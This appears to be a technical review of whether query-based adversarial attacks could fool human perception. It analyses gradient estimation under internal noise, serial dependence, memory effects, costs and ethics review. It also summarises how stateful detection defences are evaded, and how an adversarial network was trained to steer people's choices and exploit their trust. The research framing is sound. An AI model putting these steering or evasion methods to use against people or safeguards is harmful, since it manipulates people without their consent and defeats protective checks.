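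Take two stimuli $s_0$ and $s_1$. In white noise, the ideal weights are just the difference between them, scaled to length 1. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between these ideal weights and the person's. If the person has no bias towards either answer, the smallest change to $s_0$ that makes the two answers equally likely is

$$\|\delta\|_2=\rho\,\frac{\|s_1-s_0\|_2}{2}.$$

The honest way to get there is to move $s_0$ halfway to $s_1$, a change of size $\|s_1-s_0\|_2/2$. An attacker who knows the person's weights needs a change only $\rho$ times as large.

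Errors in the attacker's map also increase the change he has to make to the image. Suppose he collects 1,600 answers about noise on a 32 by 32 grid, and half of the variability in the person's decisions is internal. The map's cosine with the person's true weights is then about 0.58, and the attack requires $0.5/0.58\approx 0.87$ of the honest change. Well over an hour of questions has therefore reduced the required change by 13%. With 10,000 answers, the reduction would be a little over 40%. At least in simple tasks, an attack on a linear observer would be possible but unimpressive.

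The same reasoning gives a way to test people's robustness without finding their gradient. Psychophysicists measure efficiency by comparing a person's performance with that of an ideal observer, and in Ahumada's model this efficiency is $\alpha^2\rho^2$, which can't exceed $\rho^2$. Two typical photographs are about 130 apart in L2, and half that distance is 65. To be fooled by a change of 3.9, a linear observer would need $\rho\le 3.9/65=0.06$, so its efficiency at telling the two photographs apart in noise would be below 0.4%. If the linear model holds, a person who did better than that would be safe within the crocodile budget. The model may not hold, since an observer can be efficient on average over noisy pictures and still have a steep, narrow weakness near the clean one.

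An attacker could try the steering methods within a small perturbation budget by taking ten perturbations from robust networks, letting each slider add a little of one, and asking the observer for the most crocodile-like setting. But steering depends on visible differences. When Veerabadran and colleagues altered photographs by at most 2 brightness levels, participants picked the intended one of a pair 52% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would need about 2,500 choices for the preference to be two standard errors above chance, and that is for a single comparison. Robust networks might supply better small perturbations than the networks in that study, which had no adversarial training. If the preference rose to 60%, a hundred choices would be enough.

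## Inconsistent answers as an obstacle to step-by-step search

More trials are enough to overcome internal noise in a classification image. Noise is a bigger problem for a step-by-step search, because the attacker chooses each new image based on answers that may be wrong. People's inconsistency roughly triples the number of questions the attacker needs when the test images differ visibly, and can multiply it by hundreds or more when they differ subtly.

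An attacker could average out the noise by repeating each query enough times. The visual system might still be hard to fool, though, because noise can also make a visual system more robust.

### Asking the same question twice

Experimenters measure internal noise by showing someone a series of noisy images and later showing the same images again. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* explains that any difference between the answers to identical images must come from inside the observer. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* used blocks of 50 trials, in which the last 25 repeated the first 25 in a new order.

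The usual model adds up two influences on each decision. The external one comes from the image and is the same both times. The internal one is new each time. Let $r$ be the standard deviation of the internal influence divided by that of the external one. If the images contain no target and the observer has no bias, the chance of giving the same answer twice is

$$P(\text{same})=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{1}{1+r^2}.$$

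When a target is present, people agree with themselves more often because they are right more often. Someone who is right on 75% of trials would give the same answer in both rounds 62.5% of the time even if the errors in the two rounds were unrelated. Experimenters therefore need both the agreement rate and the accuracy to calculate $r$.

People typically repeat their answer on only about three trials in four. Green drew attention to this in hearing experiments in 1964 and estimated $r$ at about 1. *Noise power fluctuations and the masking of sine signals* cites his work and two later hearing studies for the claim that internal noise is as large as the external noise or several times larger. Burgess and Colborne (1988) found a ratio of about 0.75 when people looked for a simple visual target.

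By 2010 there were 419 comparable estimates from 40 people, covering both sight and hearing, with an average of 1.35. Simple patches of light gave values of 0.8 to 0.9, close to those of Burgess and Colborne. Natural scenes, the stimuli most like an attacker's photographs, gave 1.3 to 1.4. Even a perfect model of these observers could have predicted only 70% to 84% of their individual answers, which also limits how well any surrogate can do.

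Some of this variability may originate in the eye's optics. Ng, Pham and colleagues, in *Internal noise may not be so internal*, point out that every eye has optical errors that weaken the signal before any neuron responds, so the brain may be less noisy than the estimates suggest. This hardly helps an attacker, who faces the same signal-to-noise ratio whatever its cause.

### How much noise adds to the cost

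The earlier formula for estimating a gradient from random probes assumed consistent answers. To add internal noise, let $r$ be its standard deviation relative to the effect that the probes have on the decision. The answer to probe $u_b$ is now the sign of $g\cdot u_b+r\,\eta_b$, where $\eta_b$ is a fresh standard normal number. This shrinks the average component along the true gradient from $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ to

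$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}} .$$

The errors in all the other directions stay as large as before, since every answer still counts as $+1$ or $-1$. The number of trials for a given accuracy is therefore

$$B\approx\frac{\pi}{2}\,d\,(1+r^2)\,\frac{\cos^2\theta}{1-\cos^2\theta}.$$

A ratio of 1 doubles the number of trials, and a ratio of 3 multiplies it by ten. The average human ratio of 1.35 multiplies it by 2.8, so the full-resolution estimate takes 186 hours instead of the 66 it would take with a consistent observer.

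That is a nuisance but not a barrier. However, these ratios come from images with plainly visible noise, and $r$ depends on how large the probes are. Burgess and Colborne found that part of the internal noise grows with the noise in the image, at about 0.6 to 0.8 times its size, while the rest stays constant. For probes of size $\beta$, this gives

$$r^2\approx k^2+\left(\frac{c}{\beta}\right)^2,$$

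with $k$ around 0.7 and $c$ the probe size whose effect equals the constant part of the noise. Very large probes bring the cost down to about one and a half times the noiseless figure and no further. With very small ones the constant part dominates, and halving the probe nearly quadruples the number of trials.

The experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues gives a rough estimate of $r$ for subtle changes. On a normal curve, the 52% preference they found with perturbations of 2 brightness levels corresponds to a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, so the noise in the comparison was about 20 times as large as the perturbations' effect. Differences between people and between photographs probably account for some of that noise. The table shows how various ratios would affect the 27-minute search of 1,024 coarse patterns.

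| Ratio $r$ | Where it comes from | Same answer twice, if 75% correct | Trials multiplied by | 27-minute search takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A perfectly consistent observer | 100% | 1 | 27 minutes |
| 0.75 | Burgess and Colborne | 78% | 1.6 | 42 minutes |
| 1 | Green | 74% | 2 | 54 minutes |
| 1.35 | Average of the 419 estimates | 70% | 2.8 | 76 minutes |
| 3 | Illustration | 65% | 10 | 4.5 hours |
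| 20 | Changes of 2 brightness levels | 63% | 401 | 180 hours |

Even the last row understates the attacker's difficulty, because those perturbations came from a guide network and random probes would have much less effect. If the guide's gradient had a cosine of 0.1 with the person's, a random full-resolution probe of the same size would have about a fortieth of the effect, and the factor would be around 600,000.

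Only the final image has to be subtle, so the attacker can probe with large, obvious changes and then take a small step in the direction they reveal. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues lengthened the probes of HopSkipJump for this reason, since shorter ones get noisier answers from the target. But long probes, like the noise in a classification image, can miss a weakness very close to the clean photograph. Short probes could find it, but the noise in the answers means they need many more queries.

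### Why bisection breaks down

The bisection in HopSkipJump relies on every answer being right. Suppose the blends run from the bananas at 0 to the crocodile at 1, and the boundary is at 0.3. The person should call the first blend, at 0.5, a crocodile. If they happen to press "bananas", the attacker discards the half that contains the boundary. Even if every later answer is correct, the search then converges to 0.5 instead of 0.3.

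If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all 26 halvings for a full-size photograph are correct only about a quarter of the time. A person would do worse, because their answers become less reliable as the search nears the boundary, where by definition they are equally likely to press either button. Majority voting helps little near the boundary. If 51% of answers to a blend are "crocodile", the attacker needs about 10,000 answers to put that majority two standard errors above chance.

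Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits by randomly changing some of its answers. The perturbations that HopSkipJump found were nearly four times as large with 5% of answers changed, and six times as large with 10% changed. Making each query three times and taking the majority answer largely undid the increase at 5%, but at 10% the perturbations were still about twice their original size.

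The PopSkipJump attack replaces bisection with a search that allows for errors. It models the probability of each answer as an S-shaped curve along the line, and estimates the curve's position, its steepness and the rate of purely random answers. It always queries the blend whose answer should be most informative about these three numbers, and stops when another query on the line would save less than one probe later. On the digits, this kept the perturbations at their original size at both error rates, with only slightly more queries than HopSkipJump. Psychologists fit much the same curve to people's answers, with the lapse rate in place of the rate of random answers.

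Random errors matter much less once the attacker averages over probes. If a fraction $\nu$ of answers is flipped, the number of probes needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\nu)^2$, which is only 1.23 when 5% are flipped. An attacker targeting human perception would therefore do better to use most questions as probes and only a few to locate the boundary exactly.

### Deliberate noise as a defence

Some designers of networks add randomness on purpose. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) proposes adding fresh Gaussian noise to every image that anyone submits. An attacker who sees scores typically submits an image with and without a small probe and compares the two. Let $\mu$ be the size of his probe and $\tau$ the size of the defender's noise. If the score is roughly linear nearby, the number of queries he needs grows by

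$$1+2\left(\frac{\tau}{\mu}\right)^2 .$$

This is the same $(1+r^2)$ factor, except that the noise enters twice because each comparison takes two queries. Noise of the same size as the probe triples the number of queries needed. The defender can't raise $\tau$ very far, because too much noise would change the network's answers to ordinary users.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, tested a similar defence against eight attacks. They report that small noise neutralizes most query attacks and barely reduces the network's accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion using the PopSkipJump attack. They found that networks that randomly drop some of their units, add noise to the image, or crop and resize it were hardly more robust than the same networks without randomness.

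The two results are compatible because noise defeats attacks that assume exact answers, while PopSkipJump adapts to the noise by using more queries. At high noise levels it may need a million queries, which take a minute or so of computing for the small digit network. A person would need over 800 hours to give a million answers. A defence that only slows an attack is therefore weak for a network but could be quite effective for a person.

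White-box attackers can also average over the noise by running the network several times at each step, computing a gradient for each random draw and moving in the average direction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues credit Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) with defeating many random defences by adapting white-box attacks to noise.

Random and deceptive defences are still appearing. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) target attackers who see scores, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) targets such attackers when they adapt to the defence. People don't reveal scores, so they already have the protection that hiding or scrambling them could give.

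### A veil or a safeguard?

An attacker who could collect unlimited answers to every image, with fresh noise each time, would know the probability of each answer exactly. If he could then find a tiny change that flipped the person's usual answer, the noise would only have been hiding a vulnerability. If he couldn't, the person would be robust, and the noise might be one of the reasons.

How noise affects the search depends largely on where it enters. Suppose it enters after the visual system has reduced the image to a single number $s(x)$, just as that number is compared with a criterion. Then noise of any size makes the boundary between answers harder to find without moving it, because the usual answer still changes exactly where $s(x)$ crosses the criterion.

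Noise at the input is different, because everything after it has to work on disturbed images. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, turns this into a proof. The defender adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the majority answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every number of the image, and a share $p>\tfrac12$ of noisy copies gets the right one. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

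$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. The worst case is a flat boundary. If a share $p$ of the noise lands on the right side of it, the image must be a distance $R$ away, and a shorter step can't reach it. Any other shape of boundary with the same $p$ is at least as safe.

The proof requires only the classifier's answers, so it would apply even to a person. An experimenter could show noisy copies of a banana photograph and count how often people choose "banana" over "crocodile". With $\sigma=0.1$ and 99% correct answers, the proof guarantees a safe radius of 0.23, but the crocodile conjecture's budget allows a change of up to 3.9. Lapses make it hard to measure a much higher accuracy, and even with 999,999 correct answers in a million, the radius would be less than 0.5. The guarantee also covers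 only the majority answer to noisy copies and does not directly cover what people see in the clean photograph.

Early noise in the eye or brain could protect people in a similar way, though it isn't pixel noise. In models of the repeated-image experiments, internal noise usually enters late, just before the decision, but brain recordings suggest that much of it arises earlier.

### Networks with noise like the brain's

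Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, replaced the first stage of a ResNet-50 with a model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. The model's filters respond to edges and stripes and are set to match measurements from monkeys. Its units respond noisily, both in training and afterwards, with a variance equal to their mean response. The white-box attack averaged ten gradients at every step to reduce the effect of this noise. The modified network still classified 51.1% of attacked images correctly, compared with 16.4% for the original.

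Without the noise, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 percentage points. This drop doesn't show whether the noise had merely obscured the gradients, because averaging ten of them may not have been enough to cancel it out. Dapello and colleagues therefore took a network trained with noise and switched the noise off while they attacked and tested it. The network kept more than half of its advantage over the original. Since there was no noise to obscure the gradients, this remaining advantage must be real robustness, which the later layers had acquired by learning to cope with unreliable input.

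The perturbations in these tests were at most one brightness level in L∞. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tried eight levels, with a smaller network and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A gradient attack reduced the brain-like network's accuracy to 9.5%, about chance, while an adversarially trained network kept 31.5%. The crocodile conjecture's limit of about two and a half levels lies between these two perturbation sizes, so neither test measures how much brain-like noise would help at that limit.

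Su and Kempe also used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is normally at least as strong as the simple gradient attack. Against the noisy network it was weaker, leaving accuracy at 27.6%, slightly above the adversarially trained network's 26.2%. AutoAttack alone would have made the two networks look about equally robust. The noise presumably misled AutoAttack, so much of the noisy network's apparent robustness in this test was not real.

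The monkey measurements may not be essential. When Su and Kempe replaced them with a standard mathematical filter bank and plain Gaussian noise, accuracy under the gradient attack rose to almost 25%. However, the noise reduced accuracy on clean images from 76% to 46%.

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) examined how noise makes networks harder to attack. Noise turns a network's response to one image into a cloud of possible responses. A small enough attack moves the response within the same cloud, where the later layers have already learned to give the right answer. More noise makes the cloud larger and so protects against larger attacks, but eventually the clouds for different objects overlap and the network starts to misclassify clean images. Adversarial training instead keeps the effect of a small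 perturbation small as it passes through the layers.

The same researchers found this protection in networks that recognize spoken words, where they added noise after a model of the inner ear. A moderate amount of noise worked best. Training with noise again improved robustness even when they turned the noise off for the attack, and leaving it on improved robustness further.

Human vision has developed with noisy neurons from the start, so it may well have acquired some of the same robustness. The test that separated the two effects in networks is impossible in people, because nobody can switch off a person's neural noise. If people do resemble these networks, an attacker who made the full $(1+r^2)$ times as many queries would recover an accurate gradient, but small steps along it would achieve less than they would against an ordinary network.

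## Why a human observer cannot be reset between trials

In an attack by repeated questions, a person sees many near-copies of the same photograph. After a hundred of them, the person is a slightly different observer than at the start. Some of these changes fade quickly, and an attacker can plan for them with little trouble. Others last, because people can't forget on request what a picture contains. The attacker can bring in new people, but then he is attacking an average observer and may miss weaknesses peculiar to one person.

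### The last image and the next one

Someone who stares at a waterfall and then looks at the rocks beside it sees the rocks drift upwards for a few seconds. The visual system has adapted to the downward motion, which biases later perception in the opposite direction. *Laws of concatenated perception* notes that the appearance of brightness, colour and motion depends on what came just before.

Adaptation matters here because an attacker's queries are nearly identical. If looking at bananas for an hour makes the next image look slightly less like bananas, the attacker is measuring the decision boundary of an adapted observer, and his perturbation may stop working after the observer takes a break. The size of this shift is hard to predict, since a bias in perceived brightness or motion doesn't translate directly into a bias between "bananas" and "crocodile".

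Serial dependence biases reports in the opposite direction. Fischer and Whitney demonstrated it in 2014 with Gabor patches, which are small blurred patches of stripes. According to *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response*, participants' reports of a patch's tilt were biased towards the tilt of the previous patch when the two tilts were similar. An attack that shows an observer near-copies of one image could produce the same kind of bias, because the images are similar by design. *Quantifying effects of inattention on serial dependence in numerosity and orientation judgments* reports that the effect also occurs in judgements of facial identity and emotion.

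Researchers disagree about whether the pull depends on a stimulus's position on the retina or in the outside world. *The perceptual continuity field is retinotopic* reports three experiments in which the pull was strongest when successive stimuli fell on the same part of the retina. It was still present when they were 22 degrees of visual angle apart (about 25 cm at the viewing distance Elsayed and colleagues used), but not at 44 degrees. *Perceptual History Acts in World-Centred Coordinates* argues that position in the outside world matters instead. An attacker could escape the pull by moving each query to a different part of the screen only if the second account is right, because people look straight at whatever they are judging, which puts every image on the same part of the retina.

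Both of these studies place the effect in perception itself, but *Characterizing serial dependence* attributes it to the participant's previous response, and *Serial dependence*, a study of memory load, treats the role of memory and decision-making as unsettled. A pull towards the previous response would be easier for an attacker to correct for, because he has a record of every response.

The pull of earlier images may be strongest near the decision boundary, where the attacker makes most of his queries. According to one theory, the visual system relies more on the recent past when the current image is unclear. Gallagher and Benton tested this in *Stimulus uncertainty predicts serial dependence in orientation judgements* (2022) by varying the noise in their stimuli. Uncertainty about the current stimulus affected serial dependence, but they found no good evidence that uncertainty about the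 previous one did, so they consider the theory only partly supported. The effect may also apply to images near the boundary, although these are unclear because they fall between two answers rather than because they are noisy.

Serial dependence might also give people some protection. When glare briefly hides a tree, it is reasonable to assume the tree is still there. The same reliance on the recent past could weaken the effect of an adversarial change that appears briefly in an otherwise stable scene, but not the effect of one that was there from the start.

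### Changes that last

Mooney images are photographs reduced to pure black and white. They are hard to recognize because, as *MooneyMaker* explains, a viewer can't tell whether an edge belongs to an object or to a shadow. *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity* used a set with the hardest images already removed. On average, people recognized 56% of the remaining images and took about six seconds.

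According to *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, most Mooney images (two-tone versions of photographs) remain unrecognizable even after several showings. But once people have seen the original photograph, they recognize the two-tone version effortlessly for "days, months, even a lifetime". *Mooney face stimuli for visual perception research* similarly notes that a viewer who has seen the face in such an image finds it difficult not to see it again. In *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception*, 19 people saw each of 33 Mooney images six times before seeing its greyscale original and six times after. The Mooney image was identical all twelve times, so any difference between the earlier and later showings had to come from the observer.

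This is a problem for an attacker because the Boundary Attack and the targeted form of HopSkipJump both start from a clear picture of the crocodile, so the first query shows the participant what to look for. When only traces of the crocodile are left, the participant may still find them, while a new participant would see only bananas. The attack would then appear to succeed with a smaller perturbation than would work on a new participant.

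The opposite error can also occur if, after a few hundred trials, a participant realizes that every image is a doctored picture of the same bananas and answers "bananas" regardless of how each one looks.

Practice also makes people better at telling similar things apart, which psychologists call perceptual learning. Even the control group in Talbot and colleagues' moth task ended well above chance. An attacker has no reason to tell participants whether they were right, so they would probably learn more slowly, but 20,000 trials on one photograph is a lot of practice. That practice might even help the attacker by making the answers more consistent, although the answers would then come from an observer with very unusual experience.

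### Which parts of an attack suffer

Serial dependence does little harm to a gradient estimate from random probes. Suppose that the previous probe $u_{b-1}$ sways the current answer with a strength $h$ relative to the current probe $u_b$. With internal noise $r$, the answer is the sign of

$$g\cdot u_b+h\,(g\cdot u_{b-1})+r\,\eta_b .$$

Because the attacker draws every probe at random, the previous probe is unrelated to the current one, and its pull acts as more noise. The number of trials grows by a factor of $1+r^2+h^2$ instead of $1+r^2$. With the average human $r$ of 1.35 and a pull a third as strong as the current probe ($h = 1/3$), the increase is about 4%. The attacker can remove some of this noise by including earlier images and answers in his statistical model, an approach that Bak and Pillow discuss for experiments in general.

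The attacker can tolerate a slow drift in the boundary here too. If adaptation shifts the answers from an even split to 90% "crocodile", each trial provides about half as much information, and the attacker can restore the even split by moving his images slightly towards the bananas.

Bisection suffers more, because each query depends on the answer to the one before. Twenty-six halvings should locate the boundary to within one part in 67 million of the line between the two photographs. If the boundary moves by 1% of that line in the meantime, the attacker wastes every halving after the seventh. Asking the same question several times in a row is also less useful than it seems, because each answer can influence the next. If neighbouring answers have a correlation of $c$ that fades steadily over later trials, $n$ answers are worth only about

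$$n\,\frac{1-c}{1+c}$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.2, for example, leaves two-thirds of their value.

Observers can also change during ordinary psychophysics experiments. Doll, Veltink and Buitenweg (2015), in *Observation of time-dependent psychophysical functions and accounting for threshold drifts*, used simulations to study how estimates suffer when an observer's threshold drifts, for instance through habituation. Bak and Pillow note that when a computer chooses each stimulus based on the observer's earlier answers, the observer may adapt to those stimuli. Experimenters usually assume that well-trained observers stay stable throughout an experiment, but Bak and Pillow consider that an open question.

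### Networks that keep a record of queries

Some defences deliberately give a network a kind of memory. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, stored each user's recent queries and measured how closely a new query resembled its 50 nearest neighbours among them. To compare images by appearance instead of pixel by pixel, they used a second network that converts each image into 256 numbers. If a query was too close to its neighbours, the defence flagged an attack and the user lost the account. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

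On small photographs, the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 detections. NES, an attack that estimates gradients, took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is close to the fastest rate that a rule based on 50 neighbours allows. The attacks still succeeded every time, but only if the attacker could keep opening new accounts.

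*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with a store of image fingerprints from all users, so an attacker gains nothing by opening new accounts. It detected most attacks after two to six queries, and no attack succeeded when it refused every query it flagged. The defender has to empty the store every day or two, but an attacker who waited for each emptying would need about three years to finish an attack, according to an estimate cited in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023).

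Feng and colleagues found a faster way, in which the attacker uses refusals to learn something about which images the defence treats as similar, then adjusts later queries accordingly. Their attacks raised success rates against four such defences, including Blacklight, from near zero to almost 100%.

A stricter rule would catch more attacks but also flag more innocent users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives limits on how well any such defence can catch attacks while sparing innocent users, and shows that the trade-off worsens for the defender as the attacker spreads his probes more widely.

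Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that innocent near-copies are common in practice, such as in surveillance video. Their defence also checks whether the network's scores for similar images depend on one another over time, as they do when an attacker bases each query on earlier answers. It detected up to 100% of attacks with at most 6% false alarms, and they report that it withstands the attacks of Feng and colleagues.

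These defences refuse queries or ban users but leave the network unchanged, so the answers an attacker does get remain comparable. A human observer answers every question, but memory keeps changing the observer, which makes the answers less comparable. Human vision also isn't set up to detect attacks. It receives near-copies of the same image all day, usually because the scene hasn't changed.

Still, spreading queries out should also help an attacker against people, because more varied images ought to cause less adaptation and larger probes get more consistent answers.

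### Shuffling, waiting and replacing the observer

An attacker can shuffle the probes within a round but must keep the rounds in order. He can still space out near-copies of the same photograph by running several attacks at once. With twenty photographs in rotation and three seconds per trial, near-copies would come a minute apart, and he would lose no time. If he instead paused for a minute after every trial, collecting 20,000 answers would take 350 hours rather than 17.

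Shuffling the trials and waiting between them weaken the short-lived effects, but neither makes an observer forget the crocodile. If memory for Mooney images is typical, even a break of several months might not be long enough for the observer to forget.

Recruiting new observers solves this problem but takes many more people. If each person gives 50 answers, 20,000 answers take 400 people. If an observer can't be used again after seeing the crocodile once, the attacker needs 20,000 people, about eleven times as many as Zhou and Firestone recruited for all their experiments.

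### What a crowd cannot reveal

Pooling answers from many people also changes what the attacker is measuring. Split each person's gradient, scaled to length 1, into a part that everyone shares and a part peculiar to that person. Let $\kappa$ be the shared part's portion of the squared length, and suppose that the individual parts point in unrelated directions. As the crowd grows, these individual parts cancel, and the average approaches the shared part. Its cosine with any one person's gradient is then

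$$\cos\theta=\sqrt{\kappa}.$$

If the component people share makes up a quarter of the squared length of each person's gradient, the crowd's gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with an individual's, and an attack on that individual needs a perturbation twice as large as the ideal one. If they share 1%, it needs to be ten times as large. Collecting more answers from the crowd can't reduce these factors. The average may even miss a strong weakness. Suppose a fine pattern makes half of all people more likely to answer "crocodile" and the other half equally less likely. The two effects would cancel in the pooled estimate, but an attacker who knew which way the pattern pushed each person could use it against anyone.

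Under these assumptions, $\kappa$ equals the cosine between two people's gradients, so an experimenter could in principle estimate it by comparing their classification images, after allowing for the errors in each. In the digit experiments of Wei and colleagues, pooled answers improved the researchers' predictions about four times as much as adding one person's own answers did afterwards. People therefore seem to share much of what affects their reading of an ambiguous digit. But a few hundred answers would reveal only the most obvious individual differences, so this is weak evidence about fine patterns in clear photographs.

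Pooling answers across people also can't test one of the access explanation's more distinctive predictions, that the best perturbations may work only on the person whose answers shaped them. A sensible compromise would be to learn from a crowd what works across people, then refine it in a short session with one person.

### Steering people through what they learn

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used people's memory as a means of attack. Their experiments were about choice, not perception. The participants could see everything clearly, and the attacks relied on how people respond to feedback and to the order of events. The method had three stages:

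1. Record people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and train a recurrent network to predict their next choice from everything that has happened so far.
2. Train a second network, the adversary, to steer this model towards a chosen behaviour.
3. Let the trained adversary loose on new people. In two of the three tasks, the model followed each person's choices, and the adversary used its estimate of that person's state to decide what to do next.

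The second stage avoids the reset problem by training the adversary on a model of a person, which can be reset as often as necessary and also imitates how people change from trial to trial. Dezfouli and colleagues explain that training the adversary directly on people would take too many samples and too long.

In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley face meant they had won a cent. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it could decide when. Using a model trained on data from 484 people, it got 157 new participants to choose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they favoured neither. It mostly placed the other square's rewards on trials where the person was unlikely to choose that square and so unlikely to see them.

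The adversary's success depended on how well the model it was trained against matched human choices. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm instead of human data. Against the model of human choices, this adversary reached only 58.1%, while the one trained on human data reached 76.4%.

In the second task, participants pressed a key for a common shape and had to hold back for a rare one, which appeared on 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could only rearrange the order of the trials, and it had no information about each person's responses. The 139 participants who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The shapes were as different as an orange circle and a blue triangle, so the errors were probably failures of attention or self-control, not of recognition.

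The third was a ten-round investment game in which the adversary decided how much of each investment to repay. One version, trained to maximize its own earnings, repaid generously early and then exploited the trust it had gained. Another, trained to be fair, left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings.

The 70% in the first task doesn't show that people misjudged anything, even though it is much higher than the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues got with their smallest image changes. A participant who saw one square rewarded more often had good reason to prefer it.

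Later work supports the general approach. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) held a competition to design reward schedules that would bias people's choices. A schedule based on a quantitative model did better than those based on qualitative psychological principles. People also differ in how easily an adversary can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues classed 36% of participants as resistant, and a baseline measure of participants' behaviour partly predicted their susceptibility (a correlation of −0.60).

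A visual version would need a model of how each image changes the response to the next, and would search for a sequence of images instead of a single perturbation. The last image might then be an unaltered photograph, which the standard definition of an adversarial example doesn't cover. The model could also fail where it matters most, because an adversary may push people into states that never occurred in the training data, as Dezfouli and colleagues warn. For experiments that aim at a particular behaviour, they suggest retraining the model on the new responses and repeating the process, much like the iterative psychophysics that Guo and colleagues propose.

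## Cost, fatigue, consent and ethics review

A researcher could collect twenty thousand answers from one person about one photograph for a few hundred dollars, and an ethics committee would probably approve the study. The cost becomes prohibitive only when the test images differ so little that people's answers are mostly noise. Ethics rules prevent researchers from running some experiments, but an attacker can ignore them. Online companies already experiment on millions of people without asking for their consent, although these experiments change what people read and choose, not how they see.

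### The price of an answer

Researchers often recruit participants through websites that charge by the hour. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* sets a minimum wage of $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. MobLab's *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated* has the same minimum and recommends $10. Prolific adds a fee of a third of the wage for universities and about 43% for companies, so a university paying $12 an hour spends $16 in all. At 1,200 answers an hour, each answer costs about 1.3 cents.

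Querying a network is far cheaper than questioning a person. Gaziv and colleagues used between 200 and 2,000 gradient steps per image, and a single graphics processor finished 100 images within five minutes. Even at 200 steps per image, that is at least 240,000 steps an hour. Assuming the processor rents for $2 an hour, each step costs less than a thousandth of a cent. A person's answer costs at least 1,600 times as much and provides far less information.

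| Search | Answers | Network | Perfectly consistent person | Person with average internal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient within 1,024 coarse patterns, cosine 0.5 | 540 | Under 1 cent | $7 | $20 |
| HopSkipJump, as tested on ImageNet | 20,000 | 17 cents | $270 | $750 |
| Gradient at full resolution, cosine 0.5 | 79,000 | 66 cents | $1,050 | $3,000 |
| Boundary Attack, until it stops improving | 1.2 million | $10 | $16,000 | $45,000 |

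The last column multiplies the number of answers by 2.8, the factor for random probes with clearly visible changes. It is only a rough guide for the two complete attacks, which also depend on finding the boundary.

Apart from the last row, these are ordinary research expenses. The 138,000 answers that Guo and colleagues collected would cost about $1,800 at the same rate.

By the earlier estimate, an attacker who used tiny probes, with random changes of 2 brightness levels, might need 600,000 times as many answers as he would from a consistent observer. A full-resolution gradient would then take about 47 billion answers and cost more than $600 million. The cost of human answers therefore mainly hinders attacks on weaknesses that exist only very close to a clean photograph, if there are any.

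### Tired participants

Long sessions cost more per hour. Prolific cites research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025) that suggests paying about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and about $16 an hour for half-hour studies. One person would need 34 half-hour sessions to give 20,000 answers. At the higher wage, the sessions would cost about $360, including the university fee.

Attention can fall well before the end of a session. In an experiment published by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1948, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported whenever it made a double jump. They missed about one double jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Double jumps were rare, which makes it harder to stay alert, so the attention of people who answer a question every three seconds may not decline in the same way.

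Even a decline that large would harm a gradient estimate only moderately. By the earlier formula for random errors, the estimate needs 23% more trials if an observer presses a button at random on one image in ten, and 78% more if the observer does so on one in four.

Short sessions should avoid much of the problem. Participants in the study by Guo and colleagues worked in blocks of 100 trials and got nearly all the attention checks right. But short sessions add overhead. Gaziv and colleagues spent 30 of every 130 trials on warm-up and checks, so each useful answer required 30% more trials.

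Fatigue matters more when the attacker tests his finished image, because viewers' lapses look like successful attacks unless he mixes in control images and counts only the errors above the control rate.

### What ethics review allows

In the United States, federally funded or regulated research on people generally has to follow the Common Rule. Its current text, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, normally requires researchers to tell participants what the study is for, how long it will take, what they will have to do and what the risks are. Participants can leave at any time without penalty. Unless the study is exempt, it needs approval from a review board of at least five people, including someone from outside the institution.

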